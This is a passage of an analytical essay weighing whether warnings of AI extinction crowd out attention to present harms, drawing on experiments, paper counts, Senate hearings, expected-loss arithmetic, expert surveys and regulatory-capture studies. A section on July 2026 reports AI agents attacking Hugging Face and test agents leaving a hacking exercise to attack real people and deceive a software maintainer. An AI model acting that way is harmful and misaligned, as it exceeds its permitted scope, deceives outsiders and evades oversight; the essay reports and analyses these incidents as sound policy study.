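| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

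If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, a drop of 0.42 in May that narrowly misses significance after the adjustment, which is too close to ignore. But the drop disappeared in the June experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement about immediate harm instead of one chosen at random. The June estimate and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That rules out a drop as large as May's, at least among Americans, since Hoes and Gilardi did not repeat the test in Britain.

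The February result even suggests the opposite, since people who had read about extinction also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In June, all the groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

So far these findings count against the distraction argument, but a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. The critics' argument depends on attention being scarce, and rating scales remove that constraint. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings, which force a choice, in the first two experiments, but they draw their published conclusion from the ratings. The scale is also crude. Participants gave existential and immediate risks about the same score for impact, which is odd if they took "existential" literally.

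The experiments also cannot show what happens after years of such headlines, or how they affect officials, editors and people who award grants. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people humanize chatbots, likewise treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open whether such discussion diverts funding or regulators' attention.

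Google searches from 2023 provide a rough check outside the laboratory. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and for the AI Now Institute were higher after that spring's warnings about extinction than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell. But interest in AI was growing overall that year, so searches for bias might have risen more without the warnings.

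On present evidence, reading about extinction does not make people care less about immediate harms in the short run. To test the long run, researchers could follow the same people through a burst of alarming news, such as the week in September 2026 when extinction warnings led the headlines, and ask them to divide a fixed budget between extinction risk and immediate harms.

### Research effort

Public concern is weak evidence of what researchers work on. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then put each in one of eight categories.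 They divided the credit for shared papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Company research increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Most of this work examines models before release, and Strauss and colleagues found much less company research on what happens once people are using them. They write that ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers", but elsewhere say, more cautiously, that the subject is far more prominent in academic work.

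They also searched titles and abstracts for areas where they consider the risks high, including medicine, finance, misinformation and chatbots that manipulate their users. These areas accounted for only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

The division between research before and after release doesn't match the division between future catastrophe and present harm. A company that checks a hiring model for racial bias before selling it is working on a present harm, but because each paper could have only one category, that work might appear under testing. The alignment category also includes making a chatbot useful, which is a large part of what makes it worth buying, so an increase in alignment papers need not mean an increase in papers on extinction.

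Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" (existential-risk) ideology. Their evidence for the ideology's influence is mainly historical. Alignment and evaluation research has roots in the philosophy of existential risk, which they say spread through the companies and then into university centres. This history may be right, but it doesn't explain why a company chose a particular project in 2024.

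The paper counts from Strauss and colleagues favour the view that companies neglect some present harms for commercial reasons rather than because they are preoccupied with extinction. That preoccupation should lead companies to neglect all present problems, including hallucinations (false statements that models make up) and errors in code that models write, whereas a company trying to keep its customers should study these errors because customers notice them. Companies published 24 papers on such errors and universities published 28, although universities published more than twice as many papers overall. On misinformation, companies published 8 papers and universities published 53. The people misinformation hurts are often not the company's customers, and Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed records of harm could expose a company to lawsuits.

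These are small numbers from a keyword search, and I would not hang a theory on them alone.

Comparing companies would be a better test. If fear of extinction crowds out work on bias, Anthropic should neglect bias more than Meta, where senior figures have dismissed that fear. If commercial interest is responsible, the two should neglect bias about equally. Strauss and colleagues can't settle this because they did not collect papers from Meta's own website, which left them with only 64 from the company.

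Some present harms get little attention even where concern about extinction is not the main thing drawing attention away. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that researchers have overlooked deskilling (losing an ability by leaving the work to a machine) and addiction to chatbots. They cite some evidence of deskilling from Budzyń and colleagues, who found that doctors became worse at colonoscopies without AI after getting used to its help.

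Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found no papers on deskilling. The most common safety subjects were false information and discrimination or hate speech, with far fewer papers on weapons, cyberattacks and other malicious uses. They did not count work on loss of control, so their search doesn't show how much attention it received. Among the subjects they did count, papers on neglected present harms were outnumbered mainly by papers on other present harms.

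They suggest five reasons:

- the law already requires companies to deal with some harms, such as discrimination;
- companies gain from products that users trust;
- some harms are easy to spot in a single answer, while addiction builds up over months;
- easier problems produce quicker publications;
- academics follow the industry's lead.

Chalkidis and Søgaard's list does not include fear of catastrophe, and they admit that the list rests heavily on their own perception. The commercial motive is especially plain for addiction, since a company loses business when its chatbot tells people to log off.

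Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical reports that companies publish about their models, and found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the start. This seems to contradict Strauss and colleagues, whose study left out system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Both findings can be true if companies check their own products for bias but publish little research about it, in which case outsiders have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the results.

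Grants made in 2023 show no sudden collapse in funding for work on present harms. In August, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and $1.1 million over two years to Gebru's institute, DAIR. Both grants were worth more per year than the foundation's 2021 grants to the same organizations. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say when they would spend it.

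Those grants came too early to reveal a slow change, since foundations can take months to approve a grant. Critics could also say that the sums would have been larger without the talk of extinction. Grant records from 2020 to 2026 would show whether any funder moved money from one field to the other, and researchers' career histories would show whether they switched fields too. Until someone compiles both, crowding out in academic research remains an open question. For research inside companies, commercial interest explains the gaps better than extreme-risk framing does.

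### Lawmakers' agendas

A Senate hearing has a fixed number of hours, so time spent on one risk leaves less for others. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Altman, Amodei and Bengio all testified, which makes these hearings a good place to check whether catastrophe dominated the agenda in Washington.

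Leach analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, grouping short passages by theme to find the beliefs that witnesses and senators shared. The three most prominent were that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that America had to lead its development in keeping with American values. Leach concludes that these beliefs obscured existing harms, such as discrimination and energy use, because future benefits were expected to outweigh them.

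That supports the critics' complaint but not their explanation. Promises of AI's benefits did more than warnings of catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms. Altman told the senators that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems could not. At a later hearing, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

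The belief that AI was unstoppable also hurt the people warning of catastrophe. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen."

The senators gave some attention to present problems. They held one hearing on journalism and another on election deepfakes, and they heard from Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the pause letter. Leach was also looking for beliefs that suited the industry, so finding them is not very surprising. The paper describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but its appendix puts only eight of the 21 in that category alone. More importantly, Leach did not measure how much time went to each problem. Anyone could do so from the public transcripts, and it would be a fairer test of whether catastrophe crowded out present harms.

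*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other AI documents with major activity between January 2020 and January 2026. A language model scored each document on whether it mentioned a given risk and whether it set out detailed measures against that risk.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all documents | Share of mentions with detailed measures |
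|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |

Critics can point out that weapons and dangerous capabilities come up more often than discrimination, and that the environment and working conditions, in the bottom two rows, get few mentions and even fewer detailed measures. But runaway AI, the danger that critics most often say gets too much attention, also ranks near the bottom. Cyberattacks are both a present harm and a possible catastrophe, so the third row can't be counted wholly as one or the other.

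Hung and colleagues left general laws, such as civil-rights statutes, out of their count and weighted bills that never passed the same as those that did. They also pooled six years of documents, so their totals would not show a fall in attention to discrimination after the extinction statement of May 2023.

State politicians seem even less interested in runaway AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Most of the reports came out in 2024, when warnings of extinction were already familiar. They found that 61% mentioned discrimination or toxic content and 44% mentioned misinformation. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals, which appears in 48% of the research literature they used for comparison.

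Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each state report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, and benefits scored higher overall. In agriculture, the committees named no risks. Leach found much the same pattern in the Senate.

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which at the time was decent evidence that talk of extinction had not driven present harms off the agenda. Migineishvili and colleagues recount that the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election because it saw them as barriers to innovation. Protections against present harms therefore lost ground to an argument about economic growth rather than to concern about extinction.

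The evidence on American lawmakers is against the strong claim that existential risk has taken over their agenda. Extreme-risk framing may still have moved some of their effort from discrimination or labour towards weapons and dangerous capabilities. Sorting Hung and colleagues' documents by year and extending the count past September 2026 would help to test this. So would repeating the exercise in Britain, where the government built its 2023 summit and taskforce around frontier AI and may have balanced these concerns differently.

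## Is catastrophic risk too speculative to guide policy?

Whether American lawmakers were right to spend so little effort on runaway AI depends on what counts as evidence of a danger. Court files record the names and dates of wrongful arrests, but nobody can produce a similar record for a loss of control over AI. The two research communities draw opposite conclusions from this.

### Waiting for victims

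Many critics want documented harm and known victims before policy gives a danger priority. Gebru, for example, puts the burden of proof on people who predict superintelligence, though she was criticizing company heads and the journalists who interview them, not a joint paper. Without some such requirement, funding may go to whoever tells the most frightening story. The standard also has a good record. Companies improved their face-analysis products after Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates that anyone could check, and a known victim can tell a regulator whether the remedy worked.

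Academics who build AI had their own reason to be cautious about predictions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that the field got a bad reputation for overpromising during the "AI winters", and that its researchers then came to prefer rigorous results. The author, one of those academics, still remembers a young woman who sat down and immediately asked when the "intelligence explosion" would happen.

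Defenders of the extreme-risk framing reply that if a harm is vast and irreversible, documenting it comes too late. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Jason Matheny, who argued in 2007 that politicians may not plan far beyond their own terms, and that people who invest in preventing extinction see no benefit from it themselves. Requiring documented harm before acting makes this neglect permanent, because nobody would survive an extinction to document it. The usual alternative is the precautionary principle, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarizes as the view that a lack of complete scientific certainty is no reason to hold back protection against a potential catastrophe.

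### An expected-loss calculation

A common way to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one is to multiply each harm's probability by its cost. Kasirzadeh's example is a chatbot with a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital could check the 1% figure by counting its chatbot's mistakes.

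Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can afford one of two programmes. The first would certainly prevent $300 million of harm from faulty benefit decisions. The second would inspect frontier models and halve the chance of a cyberattack that does $500 billion in damage at some point in the next ten years, which is a harm on the scale that Shevlane and colleagues call extreme. If *p* is the chance of the attack without inspections, the inspections save on average

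½ × *p* × $500 billion = *p* × $250 billion.

They beat the first programme if *p* is more than 0.12%.

| Chance of the attack within ten years | Average saving from inspections | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $25 million | Benefit decisions |
| 0.1% | $250 million | Benefit decisions, narrowly |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | Inspections |
| 10% | $25 billion | Inspections |

Reasonable people could defend any row of this table, and the historical record doesn't show which is right. ChatGPT has been public for four years without an attack on that scale. If the chance were the same every year, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 53%. Ruling out a chance of 0.12% per decade would take about 25,000 years without such an attack. The chance also isn't constant, because the models keep changing. The assumption that inspections would halve the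 chance is also a guess. If they cut it by only a twentieth, the break-even point rises to 1.2%.

The documented-harm rule amounts to setting *p*, the probability of an attack, at zero until one happens, which is also an estimate, and one nobody has evidence for. But the expected-loss calculation can be abused too, since anyone can win the argument by assuming a larger loss. This was roughly Loi and colleagues' complaint about longtermism.

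Uncertainty about *p* justifies some measures better than others. A reporting duty that cost $5 million and cut the chance of the attack by a twentieth would pay for itself at any *p* above 0.02%, while a ban on training new models would do so only at a much higher *p*. Testing models for dangerous capabilities also replaces part of the guess with a measurement. The tests proposed in the evaluation paper would therefore provide some of the evidence the critics ask for, and they are meant to do so before anyone is hurt.

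### What AI researchers guess

When catastrophes can't be counted, one alternative is to ask the people who build the systems. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the round that Grace and colleagues ran in 2024 and published in 2026. Scott Alexander cited this survey, putting the median chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or higher.

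The figure depends heavily on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one version from the 2023 round, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of the 2,778 researchers in that round, 1,321 answered this version. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This left out disempowerment, which people might survive.

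AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four versions of the extinction question from the 2023 survey. Three had a median answer of 5%, and one had a median of 10%. The 10% version asked about extinction or disempowerment *caused by human inability to control AI*, which is only one way AI could cause either. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers. In the same survey, answers about timing differed even more. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same odds on machines being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116.

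These discrepancies make it hard to tell whether estimates have changed over time. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, the same as in 2016. A median of at least 10% in 2024 would be a real change, unless it came from the kind of question that researchers had already answered with 10% a year earlier.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public Harvard event on existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talks began. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Worried people may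 be more likely to read the arguments, though safety researchers will conclude that reading them convinces people. Either way, being good at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction, which no forecaster has had any practice at.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the lab staff that it would lead to explosive growth. This gives the critics some support, since a joint paper written mainly by lab staff may start from an assumption that many academics doubt.

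Experts don't agree much about priorities either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025–2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose the concentration of power, which came second. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

The surveys can't supply a value for *p* because their questions concern extinction or disempowerment, mostly with no deadline, while the table covers one kind of attack over ten years. But they do make it hard to call a tiny value the cautious scientific position, because most of the field would disagree. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

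### July 2026

Amodei based his scenario of a hijacked internet on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave the two sides an actual case to argue about. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The attack at first seemed to involve one or two agents, but METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, later counted about 700 over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

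The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with seven models. In ten runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (in nine of its 43 runs) and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

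People who fear a loss of control see both incidents as warning signs. Nobody had told the agent at AISI to deceive anyone. AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped it. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had reported that AISI's earlier tests found no confirmed sabotage of research by any of four models. A clean result on one kind of misconduct therefore reveals little about another. In September Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the evaluation paper, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

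Others see faulty products and careless testing, for which named organisations should answer under existing law. Much of their evidence comes from AISI's own account. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. It was not watching the runs live and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. Ringer had already objected that describing what an agent "did" hides human decisions like these. Hugging Face's chief executive was sure that OpenAI had meant no harm. A negligence claim doesn't require malice, but it generally requires damage, and there was very little in this case.

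Both readings fit the facts, but neither explains all of them. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because in some runs it attacked outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI did not know at first whether the agent thought these people were fictional. It replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, which weakens the explanation that the model had simply taken the scenario for a game. But newer Claude models attacked less often, so Anthropic may be able to fix the fault as it would fix a defect in any other product. The two sides now disagree about whether such fixes will keep working as models become more capable.

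### Which claims of 2023 have aged badly

In their 2023 response to the pause letter, Bender, Gebru and their coauthors accused it of steering the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. The events of July are irrelevant if the critics meant conscious machines, but prove them wrong if they meant that software acting on its own against strangers belonged in fiction. AISI says this kind of deception was "largely theoretical" until recently. In a joint paper from July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that no model in use was dangerous enough to need the rules they proposed, but few people would now say that of a model that launches attacks nobody ordered.

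Other sceptical claims have held up. Noema's essay against the extinction statement argued that people would have many chances to stop a rogue machine, and in July people did, though in one case it took six days. The critics' insistence that companies answer for their tools is, if anything, more urgent now. The extinction statement is no better confirmed than before, because two contained break-ins with no known injuries are very far from human extinction.

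*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* observes that AI can already do so much that the subject no longer needs much speculation. This is true of hacking and deception, but the step from breaking into one company to overpowering every government still takes a lot of speculation. In the earlier example, what happened in July 2026 is a good reason to raise *p* for the $500 billion cyberattack and a much weaker one to raise it for extinction.

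Documented incidents have not produced agreement about policy either. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that agents run by Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems, and that the Trump administration still rejected calls for a slowdown.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

So far both sides have assumed that present harms and existential risk are separate. Geoffrey Hinton made this distinction on CNN in 2023, when he called his concerns "different" from Gebru's, which he did not think were "existentially serious". The philosopher Kasirzadeh quotes him as an example of the separation she wants to end. She is criticizing the older literature on superintelligence, by writers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, rather than joint papers.

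She distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, a single abrupt event is enough, such as a superintelligence seizing control. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission looks harmless.

Her illustration is set in a 2040 without superintelligence. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and nobody believes official announcements. Governments, too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, drift into wars.

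Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence for a permanent collapse. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that this is why governments need monitoring and early-warning signals. That is sensible advice, but she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie.

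The accumulative route doesn't make *p* any easier to measure. Suppose the catastrophe requires five conditions, each with a 50% chance. The chance of all five is about 3% if they are independent and 50% if they always occur together. Kasirzadeh's central claim is that such harms feed one another, which would put the chance at some unknown point between those figures.

Her distinction between decisive and accumulative risk changes what counts as relevant evidence. Disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already documented, so someone who accepts that existential risk can accumulate can also treat the critics' evidence of these harms as evidence about existential risk. She would also use different institutions for each kind of risk, with central controls like those on nuclear weapons for decisive risk, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, as financial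 regulators do, for accumulative risk. The frontier rules in the joint papers are mostly central controls. The evaluation paper counts the erosion of public discourse as an extreme risk, but it sets aside the structural risks that would cause this erosion.

Some researchers already work on both AI ethics and extreme risk. Laura Weidinger, for example, produced a catalogue of the social harms of language models that Kasirzadeh cites. She also signed *Pacing the Frontier* and objected to a "mindless race" without assurances that the technology would serve the public interest.

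Critics still have reason to be wary of this idea, because it gives present harms a higher priority when they threaten to destabilize society, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not all of them do. Kimberlee Williams's six months in jail, for example, posed no such threat. A government that ranked harms only by their contribution to a future collapse would again put her case near the bottom.

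## Who shaped the agenda, and who was left out?

Critics say that frontier labs and a small circle of academics have decided how AI harms are ranked. Gebru and Calo made this charge against company heads. Most research on the subject covers the wider industry or American policy in general, and hardly any examines joint lab–academic papers. A company can also have great influence without using it to spread fear of catastrophe, so what companies pushed for matters as well as how they did it.

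### Influence without bribes

Suppose an official has six months and two assistants to draft rules for testing AI models. A lab invites her to a workshop on biological weapons, which moves that danger to the top of her list. The lab's engineers explain how testing works, because nobody in her office knows, and show her the results they have chosen to release. After she shares a stage with the lab's head, she finds its critics a little less impressive. Much of what she learned is true, and nobody has bribed her or lied to her, but she will probably write more about weapons tests than about the pay of the people who label training data.

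In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 to study how industry influences policy. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

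| Channel | How it works | Example from the interviews | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials towards certain problems and solutions | Workshops on which AI risks matter most | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies put their case to officials directly | Private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies affect what researchers study and whose views get noticed | Research funding, computing power, seats on advisory boards | 10 |
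| Information management | Companies choose which facts to release | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical or social prestige | Executives who dismiss outside experts as outdated | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence what journalists publish | Sponsored articles and events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give officials money, hospitality or prestige | Invitations to speak | 4 |

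These numbers measure how often experts thought a channel was important, not how often it changed a rule. Showing people a list also makes it easier for them to name what is on it. But the interviewees were clearly more worried about who frames the discussion than about hospitality. Access is also lopsided. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

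Interviewees gave several examples of companies setting the agenda. They heard companies tell officials that regulation would help China win an arms race, or that open-source AI was an engine of growth. Some executives used their status to play down the danger, claiming that engineers who really understood AI were not afraid of it. These examples don't fit some critics' view that companies rely on fear of catastrophe. Others fit the critics' case better. One ethics researcher complained that companies kept attention on text and image generation, so that policing, surveillance and military uses went unexamined. The researcher also said companies treated demographic diversity in generated images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics. Companies can also narrow the agenda by focusing on a present harm that is easy to fix.

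News coverage suggests the same. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 articles and labels the methods of influence found in them and the stories used to justify those methods. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and dated from the months around the British, South Korean and French AI summits, when talk of catastrophe should have been easy to find. Yet the most common stories were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

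Labelling the articles took a lot of judgement. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers of each article chose identical methods for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. The results also depended on which articles were included, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 from the researchers' own discussion forum but in 3% of those from Reuters. Even so, both studies suggest that the industry as a whole has argued against regulation mostly by citing growth and rivalry, and much less by citing extinction. The few labs that co-write papers with academics may behave differently.

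### Too new for law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, look more closely at those labs. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of how programmers designed file-sharing networks to get around copyright law. Technology can help a company avoid an existing law. For instance, a company that trains its models on artificially generated records can argue that privacy law does not cover those records. Yew and Judge think technology can also help a company change an upcoming law, and their main example is testing models for dangerous abilities.

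They describe an argument that goes round in a circle:

1. Tests are rigorous enough for a company to promise extra safeguards if a model turns out to be dangerous.
2. The science of testing is too young for legislators to write detailed rules.
3. Governments and universities should therefore help to develop the science.
4. Their involvement makes the tests look more rigorous, and so makes the company's promise look sufficient.

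OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science was "nascent". In 2024, Amodei responded to SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large models, by saying that the science's early stage was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US government that year, while large parts of the industry fought the bill.

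Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and the second step of the circle is true. Arnold and Toner, who want more regulation, also complain that testers produce anecdotes instead of measurements. It is better to judge a company by what it will accept while the science matures. Reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers do not require a mature science of testing. A company that supports those duties and objects only to detailed test rules has a reasonable case, but one that cites immature science against every duty is stalling.

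The joint papers meet that standard to different degrees. Anderljung and colleagues wanted reliable tests before licences, which resembles the second step, but they also supported disclosure rules and whistleblower protection. The evaluation paper is closer to the circle because it treats legal duties only as options.

Yew and Judge also object to how companies increasingly advertise alignment methods in which one AI system checks or trains another with little human input. They argue that this draws attention away from the many workers who still label data and rate answers, often for contractors, and can make it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

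Yew and Judge cite an earlier argument by Rodrigo Ochigame that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" after the scandals of 2018 to shift discussion from strict rules to principles. On this account, police could adopt "unbiased" face recognition without any debate over whether they should use it at all. If Ochigame is right, companies were using concern about bias to steer debate away from strict rules before critics accused them of using extinction risk the same way.

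### Strict rules or weak ones?

In his classic 1971 theory of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that established companies want strict rules because rules keep out competitors. Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which Longterm Wiki summarizes, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. Those companies could use safety rules to enrich themselves at the expense of smaller developers and the public, and Metcalf finds existing proposals to prevent this inadequate.

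Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three brought up companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees also did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

If a strict licence and the absence of a licence can both be signs of capture, the accusation means little until the accuser says what the rules were supposed to achieve. Wei and colleagues call a policy capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. Harm to the public interest is hard to establish, since their interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. A licence for frontier models might reduce competition and also prevent a disaster, and whether that counts as capture depends on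 whether the public cares more about competition or about preventing the disaster.

Capture can happen even when advocates are sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, illustrates this with the story of the Bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported the ban because it brought them customers. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. A former congressional staffer made a similar point about academics to Wei and colleagues, saying that a company need not pay anyone to change their mind when it can raise the profile of someone who already agrees with it.

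It is more believable that labs chose co-authors who already worried about extreme risk than that they used money to win professors over. Many of the academic co-authors had this worry long before the joint papers. But this explanation remains a guess, because nobody has shown that a lab picked co-authors for their views or turned away academics with other views.

People who fear regulatory capture propose different remedies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules that legislators write for them. He concludes that legislators should rarely write rules for particular technologies and should leave most disputes to the general law, since "fraud is still fraud". Gebru also wants courts to apply existing law to AI companies, but her aim is to hold the companies to account, while Dickinson wants to protect experimentation from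 hasty legislation.

### Who brings the evidence

If companies win arguments by knowing more than anyone else, their advantage should show when they and their critics write to the same regulator. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to identify the evidence each comment cited.

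Businesses cited less than most other groups. In comments of equal length, civil society organizations gave 2.3 times as many citations as businesses, and universities gave 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often, either. Of the 38 organizations that accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

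Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. This is a fair conclusion, but they did not measure whether regulators paid attention to the comments. An official may well give more weight to a lab's uncited description of how its own model behaves than to a page of references. A company that often meets officials privately also has less need to write a persuasive comment. The study is better evidence against a different assumption, that only companies know enough to be worth consulting.

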